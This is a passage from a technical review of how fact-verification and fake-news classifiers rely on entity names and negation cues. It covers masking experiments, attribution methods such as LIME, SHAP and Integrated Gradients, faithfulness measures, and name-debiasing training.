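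The way FNC scores systems raises another doubt. A system gets a quarter of a point for correctly deciding whether an article is related to the headline. If the article is related, the system gets another three-quarters for choosing correctly among "agree", "disagree" and "discuss". Suntwal and colleagues describe their gain on FNC in terms of this score, although their table calls the figures accuracies.

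The test set contains 25,413 pairs, of which 18,349 are unrelated, according to *A simple but tough-to-beat baseline for the Fake News Challenge stance detection* (2017). The most points a system can get is

18,349 × 0.25 + 7,064 × 1 = 11,651.25

Always answering "unrelated" earns 4,587.25 of these points, or 39.4%. A system that sorted related from unrelated articles perfectly, but then chose the wrong label for every related one, would earn

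(18,349 × 0.25 + 7,064 × 0.25) / 11,651.25 = 54.5%

This is higher than the 53.59% for labels with identifiers. Matching tags are a good sign that a headline and an article concern the same topic, so the gain could come entirely from recognising unrelated articles. Hanselowski and colleagues found that three leading FNC systems similarly relied on word overlap, and wrongly labelled unrelated articles as related when they shared words with the headline.

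For models trained on FNC and tested on FEVER, the baseline is 33.3% on the development set. The deletion model scored exactly that, so it probably gave every claim the same label. Replacing names with identifiers raised the score to 46.47%, but FEVER pairs some NEI claims with random sentences, which a model could spot by checking whether the names match. Matching is clearly useful in these tests, but it is unclear whether the model used it to compare facts or only topics.

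### What masking destroys

Identifiers show whether two names are the same, but not how different names are related. Suppose the claim is that someone was born in England and the evidence gives the birthplace as London. Masking would replace these names with "location-c1" and "location-e1", and it would do the same if the evidence gave Paris. A reader needs to know which city it is to choose the right label.

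Masking dates and numbers causes similar problems. In VitaminC's example about coronavirus cases in Germany, masking could replace both 349 and 444 with "number-e1", which would hide the difference between the two pieces of evidence. The Damon Albarn pair could also fail, because "2014" and "28 April 2014" are different strings and might receive different tags.

How much a model's scores fall when names are hidden depends on the task. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a substantial drop on the RGB benchmark but hardly any change on MuSR, although both contain many names.

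Mistakes by the software add to the loss. In the Singapore Airlines example, CoreNLP recognised "Airbus A380" in the claim but not "A380" in the evidence, so the two mentions no longer matched. *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?* (2022) found that leading entity-recognition models recognised some types of name better than others. The models also made more mistakes when only the names in a sentence changed, so masking may be less reliable for unfamiliar names.

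### Later experiments with BERT

The benefit of masking also depends on the model. Panenghat and colleagues trained two models on MNLI, a general language-inference dataset, with and without entity names replaced by labels with identifiers. On test data from the same kinds of text as the training data, masking raised the accuracy of decomposable attention from 60.95% to 64.52% but lowered that of ESIM, a stronger model, from 68.84% to 68.14%. On medical text, masking barely changed the accuracy of decomposable attention (51.47% unmasked, 51.57% masked), possibly because CoreNLP does not tag diseases and symptoms.

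In *Data and Model Distillation as a Solution for Domain-transferable Fact Verification*, Mithun, Suntwal and Surdeanu (2021) then repeated the FEVER and FNC experiment with BERT. They replaced entity names with more specific labels, such as "written_work", and kept the identifiers. They also tried a teacher-student method in which the student received masked text and the teacher received the original. Training penalised the student for errors and for differences between its label scores and the teacher's.

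| BERT version | FEVER → FNC | FNC → FEVER | FEVER → FEVER | FNC → FNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | 68.93% | 73.21% | 94.15% | 96.39% |
| Masked | 54.27% | 62.99% | 91.97% | 96.22% |
| Masked, with unmasked teacher | 73.14% | 74.58% | 89.42% | 98.89% |

Masking alone made transfer worse by 14.7 points in one direction and 10.2 in the other. The opposite result in 2019 may therefore be specific to decomposable attention or to the coarser labels. Mithun and colleagues' table also lists the 2019 methods under BERT, but those figures are all identical to the 2019 results for decomposable attention, so they provide no separate evidence of how BERT performs with the coarser labels.

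BERT learned a great deal about real names in pre-training, but words like "personC1" were not in its pre-training data. Masking therefore replaces information that BERT can use with unfamiliar symbols. Mithun and colleagues similarly suggest that masking discards too much information. Their example is that a label such as "country" hides the fact that China is in Asia.

The FEVER scores in this study aren't comparable with those from 2019 because Mithun and colleagues tested on a random fifth of the training claims. The majority baseline on that test set is about 55%, so masked BERT's 62.99% is only about 8 points above it. A random split can also put claims from the same Wikipedia page in both the training and test sets, so a model could benefit within FEVER from links between names and labels that can't help it on the official development set.

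In a second study, *Students Who Study Together Learn Better*, Mithun, Suntwal and Surdeanu (2021) trained several copies of BERT together. One copy used the original text, the others used versions with different labels in place of entity names, and the training pushed their predictions to be similar. The researchers then kept the best copy. For one version of BERT, this raised the score from 66.68% to 75.37% when the model was trained on FEVER and tested on FNC. In the other direction, the score rose from 73.78% to 75.51%, but this gain was not statistically significant.

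For the transfer from FEVER to FNC, the researchers kept the copy of the model that read the original names, so its improvement can't have come from being unable to see them. Training alongside copies that saw masked names may have taught it to rely on names less, but the researchers suspect that the shared training also worked as general regularisation, discouraging overfitting of any kind.

The same study shows that more specific labels can introduce errors. For the claim that J. R. R. Tolkien created Gimli, a dwarf in *The Lord of the Rings*, the fine-grained software labelled Gimli as a location. It also gave Tolkien two tags within the evidence, "authorC1" and "authorE1", as though the name referred to two people.

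### Swapping names in trained models

All the models above were trained and tested on the same kind of text, either masked or unmasked. This shows how well a model can learn without names, but not how much an existing model depends on them. To measure that, researchers can replace a name in both the claim and the evidence without retraining the model. If another actor's name replaces Tim Roth's in both texts, the correct label stays the same, so the prediction should not change.

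Several tests of FEVER systems have changed names only in the claims. Liu and colleagues list tests that replaced names with generic terms, uncommon alternatives or ambiguous names, and say these changes disrupted retrieval. A system that fails such a test may have searched for the wrong Wikipedia page, so its errors don't show that the verifier relied on the original name.

In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) masked names in 2,554 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, and gave the claims to language models without evidence. One model, Qwen3-14B, correctly labelled 42.1% of the true claims when names were visible and 13.1% when they were masked. Overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, because the model also labelled more of the false claims correctly. Always answering "false" would have scored 67.9%.

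They attribute most of the drop to the model being unable to recall the events without the names. As a control, they tested GPT-2-XL, whose training data predates 97.5% of the claims. Masking made it accept more true claims. But GPT-2-XL scored only 60.6% on the unmasked claims, so its performance may have been too low to fall much.

Lu and Setiawan also found that masking lowered Qwen's confidence by 0.28 for true claims and by 0.09 for false ones, whereas a general drift towards "false" should affect both equally. That reasoning assumes that confidence had equal room to fall for both, but Qwen already rejected 85% of the false claims. Tagging errors may also have contributed to the drop. In a claim about a Russian COVID-19 vaccine, the software labelled the disease as a person, so the masked claim described a vaccine to fight "PERSON_1". Qwen's confidence in the claim fell from 1.00 to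 0.00, but even a model with no memory of the vaccine would have reason to reject the masked claim.

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) provides stronger evidence that models use names to retrieve facts, because it controls for the general effect of hiding words. Training language models on text with anonymised names lowered their score from 34.1 to 2.9 on questions they had to answer from memory. Masking random words at the same rate lowered it only to 28.7. The models trained on anonymised text also made better use of information supplied with a question.

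Neither result shows that a remembered fact can outweigh written evidence. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) comes closer to testing this, using natural language inference. It replaced names with random ones of the same type, which kept the correct labels unchanged. With the original names, GPT-3.5 found 92.3% of the cases in which the first sentence entailed the second, but it found 55.3% with other common names.

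## What attribution methods show about a FEVER verifier

Swapping a name or deleting a stop word tests only the words a researcher already suspects. Attribution methods score every word in an input by how much it contributed to the model's output, so they can also reveal cues nobody had thought of. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on new posts. But the high-scoring words in one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Without the headers, the classifier relied on the names of people who posted often.

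Header words have nothing to do with religion, so their high attribution scores were enough to expose the problem. A FEVER verifier is harder to judge from such scores, because even one that works properly has to use "not" and the names in a claim.

### LIME, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, makes many copies of an input with random words missing and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a linear model g that predicts the output from which words are present:

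g(z′) = w_0 + w_1 z′_1 + … + w_n z′_n

Here z′_i is 1 if the copy contains word i and 0 if it doesn't, and the weight w_i is the word's score. LIME chooses the weights that minimise

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The model's output for copy z is f(z), usually the probability of one label. The factor π(z) gives more weight to copies at a smaller distance D from the original input x, and σ controls how quickly that weight falls with distance. The term Ω(g) keeps the explanation simple, for example by limiting it to ten words. In LIME, a missing word is one that has been deleted or replaced with a neutral symbol.

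Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are words, and v(S) is the model's output when only the words in the set S are present. With n words, the score of word i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. The formula is equivalent to adding the words one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change in output when word i is added. It doesn't specify how to remove a word, so researchers must choose whether to delete it, mask it or average over possible replacements. *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski, 2026) describes the usual starting point as the model's average output.

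An input of 20 words has more than a million possible sets, so exact Shapley values are rarely practical. Kernel SHAP approximates them by fitting the same kind of linear model as LIME, but it weights a copy with k of the n words by

π(z′) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. With ten words, a copy that has one word or nine gets a weight of 0.1, and a copy that has five gets 0.0014. Kernel SHAP therefore depends mostly on copies that are nearly complete or nearly empty, while LIME depends mostly on nearly complete ones.

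Integrated Gradients works on the numbers that represent each word inside the model. It starts from a baseline input x′, often all zeros, and moves in m small steps to the real input x. At each step it calculates the gradient, which is how fast the output F changes as one of the numbers changes:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) Σ_k ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂x_i

The sum runs from k = 1 to m. The model represents each word as hundreds of numbers, so researchers must combine the scores for those numbers into one score per word. A word counts as missing when its numbers equal the baseline, and the steps between the baseline and the actual word don't correspond to any word. The method needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot apply it to a model they can only query over the internet.

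All these definitions of "missing" have the same problem with negation. Deleting "not" can reverse a claim's meaning, so the word could get a high score even if the verifier is perfect.

### An example with two words

A low score can be just as misleading. Suppose the claim is "Aristotle did not visit Athens" and the evidence is "Aristotle never went to Athens", so the correct label is Supported. We score only "not" in the claim and "never" in the evidence, keeping every other word in place. Let v be 1 if a verifier answers Refuted and 0 if it answers Supported. One verifier answers Refuted whenever the claim contains "not", and the other compares the claim with the evidence.

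| Words present | Verifier that reads only "not" | Verifier that compares |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| "Not" in the claim | 1 | 1 |
| "Never" in the evidence | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |

With two words there are two possible orders, so each Shapley value is the average of two changes. For the verifier that reads only "not", they are

φ(not) = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1

φ(never) = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

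These scores describe the shortcut correctly. For the verifier that compares, they are

φ(not) = ½(1 − 0) + ½(0 − 1) = 0

φ(never) = ½(1 − 0) + ½(0 − 1) = 0

"Not" and "never" both get a score of zero, although removing either one would change the answer. "Not" has opposite effects depending on whether "never" is present, and these cancel out in the average.

Integrated Gradients can give the same result. Suppose the second verifier's output is x_1 + x_2 − 2x_1x_2, which matches the last column of the table when x_1 and x_2 are 0 or 1. Its gradient with respect to "not" is 1 − 2x_2, which falls steadily from 1 at the baseline to −1 at the real input, so it averages zero. LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original, so it would give both words the same negative score. This would show that both words matter, but not that the model compares them.

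Subtracting the separate effects of the two words from their joint effect does distinguish the verifiers:

v(both) − v(not) − v(never) + v(neither)

This is 0 for the verifier that reads only "not" and −2 for the one that compares. Researchers would need such a number for every pair of words, though, and a 300-word input has 44,850 pairs. Few real cases would cancel out exactly, but any method that gives each word a single score can hide the comparison that verification requires.

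### Simons's comparison on ExPred

In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Simons (2023) compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients on ExPred, the two-stage verifier that Smit also studied. Simons used 100 claims each from the test and training sets of FEVER's two-label version. For each claim, LIME and Kernel SHAP used 300 altered copies of the evidence, and Integrated Gradients used 50 steps. Simons represented each missing word with a full stop, the symbol ExPred itself uses to hide text. This was sensible because ExPred's second network had seen such input in training.

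LIME and Kernel SHAP altered only the evidence, so they could not score words in the claim or show whether ExPred relied on phrases there such as "did not". Simons also built a version of Integrated Gradients that scored the claim, but used an evidence-only version to compare it with the other methods.

Simons used Kendall's tau to measure agreement between the methods. Tau is 1 if two methods rank words in the same order, −1 if they rank them in reverse, and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

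| Methods compared | Test claims | Training claims |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and Kernel SHAP | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients | 0.02 | 0.01 |

None of these values differs significantly from zero. A tau of 0.05 means two methods rank a pair of words in the same order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The near-zero agreement between LIME and Kernel SHAP is surprising, because both fit a linear model to copies of the same text. It is probably due more to the sampling than to the methods, since 300 copies were likely too few. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), the benchmark that this version of FEVER comes from, gives the average document length as 327 tokens, mostly words and punctuation marks. A linear model with 327 weights and 300 observations has many equally good solutions, so the scores depend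 heavily on which copies the program made. Simons also suspected that 300 was too few, but explaining one claim already took about half an hour.

Simons also checked whether each method's highest-scoring words were among those that ExPred's first network had selected. None matched the selection closely. Integrated Gradients came closest when Simons looked at only the top few percent of words, but it had an advantage because it explained only the second network, whose input contained full stops in place of everything the first network had rejected. Most of the real words left to score were therefore ones that ExPred had selected.

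In a survey, 19 students and IT workers from Simons's personal networks rated 15 explanations on a five-point scale. Each explanation showed a claim, ExPred's prediction and the evidence coloured by score. Participants rated whether the explanation was understandable and gave insight, and whether they would rely on the model. The median ratings for LIME and Kernel SHAP were close to 3, "neither agree nor disagree". The medians for Integrated Gradients were higher, but its ratings varied more. Participants also ranked the methods on five other claims. They most often ranked Integrated Gradients first on three of them and last on the other two, which had shorter evidence. LIME and Kernel SHAP have fewer scores to estimate when the evidence is short, so the rankings also suggest that these methods needed more copies.

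Simons concludes that Integrated Gradients performed better and helped people form an opinion. The survey supports the second conclusion, at least for this small group. But participants could not see how ExPred reached its answer, so they could judge only whether an explanation was clear and convincing.

### Testing whether the scores are faithful

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it reflects what the model actually computes. DeYoung and colleagues propose two measures of faithfulness. Let r be the part of the input x that an explanation selects, and m(x) the probability of the label that the model predicts for the full input. The measures are

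comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is how much the probability of the model's prediction falls when the selected text is removed, and sufficiency is how much it falls when only the selected text is kept. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose a verifier gives Refuted a probability of 0.95, and the explanation selects one evidence sentence. If the probability falls to 0.35 without that sentence, comprehensiveness is 0.60. If it falls only to 0.90, comprehensiveness is 0.05, and the sentence was not the main reason for the answer. This would happen if the verifier relied on "did not" in the claim.

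*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) applied these measures to text that people had marked as evidence in six datasets, including FEVER. In one FEVER example, the claim is that Puff Daddy's album *No Way Out* was released in 1997. Annotators had marked a sentence that begins "It was released on July 1, 1997" but not the previous sentence, which contains the album's title. When the model was given only the marked text, the probability of its original answer fell by 0.995. When the marked text was removed instead, the probability fell by only 0.22, so it was still at least 0.77 without the sentence that contains the date. The model seems to have relied more on the album's title than on its release date, as we would expect if it used matching names as a shortcut. But this is one example, chosen to illustrate a fault in the annotation.

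Across FEVER, removing the marked evidence lowered RoBERTa's confidence in its Refuted answers more than in its Supported ones. RoBERTa might have used evidence more for Refuted claims, or it might have answered Supported by default. To check, Carton and colleagues divided comprehensiveness (the fall in an answer's probability when the marked evidence is removed) by the fall when the model receives an empty input. For example, suppose a model gives Supported a probability of 0.70 for an empty input and is 95% confident in its answers to both a Supported and a Refuted claim. An empty input then lowers the probability by 0.25 for the Supported claim and 0.65 for the Refuted one. If removing the evidence lowers these probabilities by 0.15 and 0.39, the corrected score is 0.6 for both. In FEVER, this correction largely removed the difference between the labels, so the difference probably came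 from RoBERTa's default answer.

They also found FEVER's sufficiency scores kept changing during training after accuracy had levelled off. Two equally accurate copies of a verifier could therefore get noticeably different scores. Like other deletion tests, these measures may partly reflect the model's response to unusual input.

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) tested attribution methods on natural language inference, film reviews and tweets. To measure faithfulness, they masked the highest-scoring 10% of words, then 20% and so on, and tracked how quickly each model's performance fell. They combined this with four other measures, such as agreement with words people marked. Gradient-based methods came first or second for every combination of task and model, but the study did not include Integrated Gradients.

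How Atanasova and colleagues combined the numbers for each word into one score mattered as much as which attribution method they used. For BERT on inference data, multiplying each gradient by its input scored 0.80 overall when they took the length of each word's vector, but only 0.36 when they took the average, in which positive and negative values cancel out. LIME scored 0.81 and a random baseline scored 0.20. The researchers also found that faithful explanations did not always agree with human annotations, so the preferences of Simons's participants are weak evidence of which method best described ExPred.

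### Scoring whole pieces of evidence

Scoring sentences instead of words makes sampling much easier. Evidence with eight sentences has only 256 possible subsets, so a program can try them all. Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, applied LIME and SHAP in this way to several verifiers on four fact-checking datasets. They kept the claim fixed and removed sentences, table cells or question-and-answer pairs from the evidence. The result is an approximation of the form

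prediction ≈ intercept + Σ_i contribution(piece i)

If a verifier ignored the evidence, every contribution would be zero and the intercept would equal the whole prediction. The method therefore gives some information about how much the verifier relies on the claim, even though it never changes the claim. But Bussotti and colleagues warn that a verifier that answered Supported to everything would also have a large intercept. Comparing the intercepts of claims with and without "did not" would help distinguish the two cases, because a default to Supported should affect both groups equally.

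One of the datasets Bussotti and colleagues used was FEVEROUS, which extends FEVER with more complex claims and evidence from tables. With two possible labels, RoBERTa's Refuted answers depended mostly on the relevant evidence, while for Supported answers only the intercept was clearly different from zero. The researchers suggest that RoBERTa may have answered Supported whenever it found nothing to refute the claim. If it had mainly used "did not" as a shortcut, we would expect a large intercept for Refuted answers. On AVeriTeC's real-world claims, the intercept dominated for every label, so RoBERTa's answers there depended much less on individual pieces of evidence.

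They also used the size of the contributions to separate relevant evidence from irrelevant material. With RoBERTa on FEVEROUS, SHAP and LIME did this better than Integrated Gradients, the opposite of Simons's ranking. But both comparisons mainly measure agreement with selected text, so low agreement could mean either that the attribution method is wrong or that it correctly describes a verifier that doesn't use the relevant evidence.

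Another approach is to train the verifier to identify the evidence. *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* points out that the marked text in datasets such as FEVER contains the information needed for the right label, so finding it is part of the task. *Refining Attention for Explainable and Noise-Robust Fact-Checking with Transformers* (Bussotti and Papotti, 2025) introduced ATTUN, which adds a small classifier that uses the model's attention weights to label each piece of evidence as useful or not, and trains it together with the verifier. The table compares a RoBERTa trained with ATTUN to an ordinary RoBERTa for which SHAP is used to identify the useful evidence.

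| Dataset | Claim accuracy, ordinary | Claim accuracy, ATTUN | F1 for useful evidence, SHAP | F1 for useful evidence, ATTUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 60% | 68% | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| SciFact | 67% | 79% | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| AVeriTeC | 79% | 83% | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| FM2 | 86% | 86% | 0.27 | 0.80 |

Bussotti and Papotti argue that the extra training discourages shortcuts, because a model that relies on misleading cues will struggle to identify useful evidence. The higher accuracy on three datasets is consistent with this. But on FM2, whose claims come from players of an online game, the model became far better at identifying evidence and no better at labelling claims. A verifier could learn to identify the right sentence without using it to label the claim, so it would still need testing on contrast pairs.

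### From a suspicious word to a causal finding

An attribution score can suggest which word to remove in a rewriting test like the one Ravuru and Srivastava used for natural language inference. Their program, UNMASK, found cues with a language model instead of an attribution method. The language model processed unlabelled examples and wrote each suspected cue as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any input. A statistical test then kept only the cues that predicted a label in two separate parts of the data.

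They measured the effect of removing each remaining cue as

Δp = p(cue's label | rewritten input) − p(cue's label | original input)

A cue counted as a shortcut only if its average Δp was below −0.03. Suppose a FEVER verifier gives "Aristotle did not visit Athens" a 0.95 probability of being Refuted, and gives "Aristotle stayed away from Athens" 0.55 with the same evidence. Then Δp is −0.40. A control that rewords the claim but keeps "did not" would show how much of this drop comes from rewording in general. If "Aristotle did not travel to Athens" still gets 0.93, most of the drop is probably due to losing "did not".

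Two of Ravuru and Srivastava's results show why a correlation in the data isn't enough to establish that a model relies on a cue. Their strongest reported cue for contradiction was "always" or "every" in the first sentence combined with "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of a contradiction were about ten times as high when this cue was present, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa met the test's criterion for using it as a shortcut. They also tested 13 cues in film reviews, most of them presumably words such as "great" or "awful". These predicted the label well, but rewriting the reviews to remove them while keeping the reviewer's opinion had almost no effect on BERT. An attribution method would probably give such words high scores, and they do influence the prediction, but the rewriting test shows that BERT gives the same answer when other words express the same opinion.

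The test depends on the quality of the rewriting. In an audit of 100 rewritten examples, 94 kept the correct label. Rewriting can also change a sentence's length or style, and the program often removed several cues from an example at once, so Δp may overstate the effect of any single cue. The method would suit FEVER because Schuster and colleagues have already listed the suspected phrases.

### Tracing a name inside a language model

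Editing the text shows that a model uses a cue, but not how. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) studied this in GPT-2, an early language model, by adding a shortcut to its training data. They trained it to classify film reviews after inserting one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. The names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews. In testing, GPT-2's accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original names to 54% with the name linked to negative reviews. On negative reviews, it fell from 70% to 33% with the name linked to positive ones.

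To find which parts of GPT-2 were responsible, they ran the model on a review with the planted name and on the same review with a neutral name. They then repeated the first run, replacing the output of one internal component with its output from the second. If the prediction moved back towards the one for the neutral name, that component carried some of the shortcut's effect. The main ones were a few late-layer attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. These heads attended to the planted name and pushed the output towards its label, using information about the name that an early layer had added.

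Eshuijs and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they copied the relevant activity for the "negative" name into a run with a neutral name, which reproduced 57% of the accuracy loss on positive reviews. Second, they switched off the heads, which reduced the average accuracy loss caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on reviews with their original names by less than one point. This is much stronger evidence than a high attribution score because it shows that changing the suspected mechanism changes the model's behaviour.

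The planted names also provide a better test of attribution methods, because the researchers know which words should get high scores. LIME separated planted names from neutral ones better than Integrated Gradients. A new method based on attention heads did about as well as LIME on one measure and better on another, and it ran the model only once instead of 3,000 times.

Researchers could run a similar experiment on FEVER by planting a rare name in Refuted claims and checking whether LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients detect it. Switching off attention heads would be riskier in a verifier than in a review classifier, because the heads that attend to a name may also match it with the evidence. Researchers would therefore have to test the altered verifier on contrast pairs as well as on claims that contain the planted name.

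## Entity names in classifiers of news and COVID-19 tweets

A fake-news classifier labels an article or a post as real or fake without any evidence to check it against. It therefore can't do claim verification, but it shows how a model can use names when it has no evidence. A name can help the classifier only by bringing up stored facts or by signalling which label usually goes with that name.

Classifiers may rely on such signals because the text alone often isn't enough to tell whether a claim is true. For *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024), eight human experts and an AI annotator judged claims from 29 misinformation datasets. All nine found at least half of the claims impossible to assess without searching for evidence. In the tweet dataset TruthSeeker2023, nearly all tweets that mention politicians are labeled "false", and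 the labels vary more only for tweets that mention Trump. A classifier could do well on these tweets by treating politicians' names as a sign of falsehood.

Thibault and colleagues looked for such patterns by training a simple classifier on each dataset's 40 most frequent words. FEVER passed this check, but they had first removed stop words, probably including "not". The check is therefore better at finding names and topics than at finding FEVER's negation phrases.

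### Names whose labels changed

A link between a name and a label can also change with the news. The main example in *Generalizing to the Future* (Zhu, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) comes from Weibo, a Chinese social network, where 97% of the posts that named Donald Trump between 2010 and 2017 were real, but only 33% were in 2018. The table shows six of the paper's ten names.

| Name | Share fake, 2010–2017 | Share fake, 2018 | Posts, 2010–2017 | Posts, 2018 |
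|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 51% | 32% | 543 | 197 |
| Hong Kong | 73% | 27% | 212 | 59 |
| Donald Trump | 3% | 67% | 29 | 144 |
| McDonald's | 54% | 100% | 24 | 53 |
| Huawei | 0% | 23% | 21 | 43 |
| Lionel Messi | 0% | 89% | 8 | 95 |

The 97% for Trump comes from 29 posts, one of which was fake. With so few posts, the underlying share of fakes could have been as high as about 18%, still far below 67%, so the change is real. It is less clear that a model would learn much from 29 posts in a training set of 10,221, or from eight posts about Messi.

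Beijing and Hong Kong are much more common, but their links with the label weakened without reversing. About 25% of the training posts and about 20% of the posts from 2018 were fake. Posts about Beijing were more likely than average to be fake in both periods, so a model that had learned this link would still have gained a little from it in 2018.

A classifier that labelled every 2018 post about Trump real would miss about 96 of that year's 1,253 fake posts, or 8%. That is a rough limit on the harm his name could cause. It would be a noticeable loss, but most of a classifier's errors on later posts must have other causes.

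### A partner model that reads only names

Zhu and colleagues start from a causal diagram of the names in a post (E), the whole post (P) and its label (Y). One path runs from E through P to Y, because names are part of what a post says. The other runs directly from E to Y and represents the link between a name and a label in a particular period. They aim to keep the first path and remove the second.

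To do this, they train two models together. The main model f_P reads the whole post, while the partner f_E reads only a list of its names. Each gives a score, which is positive for fake and negative for real:

r_P = f_P(all words), r_E = f_E(names)

The combined probability that the post is fake is

ŷ = σ(α r_P + (1 − α) r_E), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

They set α to 0.8, so the main model's score counts four times as much as the partner's. The training loss is

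L = L_O + β L_E

L_O is the cross-entropy loss of the combined prediction. L_E is the loss of the partner's prediction alone, and it ensures the partner learns which names go with which label. L_E has a weight β of 0.2.

The next table shows the effect with invented scores. Suppose the partner has learned that posts about Trump are usually real, so it scores them −3 and other posts 0. The last column shows how strongly L_O pushes the main model's score towards the correct label. This strength is α times the difference between the combined probability and the correct answer (1 for fake, 0 for real).

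| Training post | r_P | r_E | Combined probability of fake | Push on the main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, names Trump | −1 | −3 | σ(−1.4) = 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Fake, names Trump | 1 | −3 | σ(0.2) = 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Real, no telling name | −1 | 0 | σ(−0.8) = 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Fake, no telling name | 1 | 0 | σ(0.8) = 0.69 | 0.25 |

With two labels, adding scores in this way is a weighted product of experts, the method that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used on FEVER with a claim-only partner. Here too, the main model learns less from the real posts about Trump, which the partner already classifies correctly, and more from the fake ones. Over many posts, this reduces the training signal that links Trump's name to real posts.

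After training, the researchers drop the partner and use only the main model's output, σ(r_P). Suppose the fake post about Trump in the table appeared in 2018. The combined model would give it a 0.55 probability of being fake, because the partner still applies the pattern from before 2018. The main model alone would give it σ(1) = 0.73.

A partner model that takes only names as input is more limited than a claim-only one because it doesn't discourage the main model from using other cues, such as writing style and emotion, which Zhu and colleagues regard as more likely to hold up over time. The main model also still receives the names as input, so it may still rely on them after the partner is dropped.

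### Small gains on later posts

To imitate real use, the researchers trained on Weibo posts from 2010 to 2017 and tested on posts from 2018. They did the same with GossipCop, a set of English-language articles mostly about celebrities, training on articles from 2000 to 2017. They added the method to five classifiers, including EANN, which is already designed to avoid memorising particular events, and BERT-Emo, which adds features for emotion. The table gives macro-F1, averaged over ten runs.

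| Classifier | Weibo, ordinary | Weibo, with partner | GossipCop, ordinary | GossipCop, with partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGRU | 71.72% | 73.18% | 77.30% | 78.42% |
| EANN | 71.62% | 73.70% | 79.26% | 79.37% |
| BERT | 76.01% | 77.14% | 78.73% | 79.69% |
| MDFEND | 70.51% | 73.13% | 79.05% | 79.70% |
| BERT-Emo | 75.86% | 77.31% | 79.12% | 80.10% |

Every classifier improved, but by less than 3 points. BERT's macro-F1 on Weibo rose from 0.7601 to 0.7714. Its accuracy rose from 84.7% to 85.5%, or about 28 more correct answers among 3,711 posts. Labeling every post "real" would have been 79.7% accurate. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the gains on GossipCop were smaller because its articles are about five times as long as the Weibo posts and contain more useful information besides names.

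They also tested the classifiers on ten months of posts from their own detection system in 2021, with 30,977 real posts and 774 fake ones. For business reasons, they report only relative gains. Macro-F1 rose by 0.57% to 2.57%, and F1 for fake posts rose by 1.12% to 6.45%. BERT's relative rise in macro-F1 was 0.60%, which must be less than 0.6 of a percentage point. EANN's accuracy fell slightly. The researchers deployed BERT-Emo with the partner, so they evidently found the gain useful.

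These results may mean that the classifiers relied on names only a little, or that the partner removed only a little of that reliance. They may also mean that the method worked well on posts with misleading names, but that such posts were rare. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which classifiers lost about 10% when the data was split by date instead of at random. If the loss was similar here, the method recovered only a small part of it.

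The partner may not account for all of the improvement, because the researchers also changed the training text. They randomly deleted or masked words in some examples and names in others, with a probability of 10%. This can make a model more robust without any partner, and they give no results for either change alone. Separate scores for posts that name Trump or Messi would have helped, because a gain concentrated in those posts would be much better evidence that the method reduced reliance on names.

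BERT-Emo's average predicted probability for fake Weibo posts rose from 0.49 to 0.58, and its F1 for real posts rose from 90.2% to 91.2%. The second increase shows that the model became better at telling the two apart, and not just more likely to label posts fake.

Later methods address the same problem in other ways. *Evolving to the Future* (2024) trains a partner on the news event behind a post and subtracts the partner's prediction at test time instead of dropping the partner. *Unseen Fake News Detection Through Casual Debiasing* (Gong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) weights training examples differently to reduce biases tied to particular news domains. *Learn over Past, Evolve for Future* (Hu, Sheng and colleagues), which shares some authors with the names-only partner work, looks for patterns in how news on a topic changes over time and uses them to select training examples.

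Names can also be useful. *Entity-Aware Dual Co-Attention Network for Fake News Detection* (2023) reports that adding entity information improved a classifier, especially on GossipCop, where adding only the names also brought small gains. The two findings are compatible, because a description of a person could help a model understand an article even if a fixed link between that person and a label does not.

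### Links and names in COVID-19 tweets

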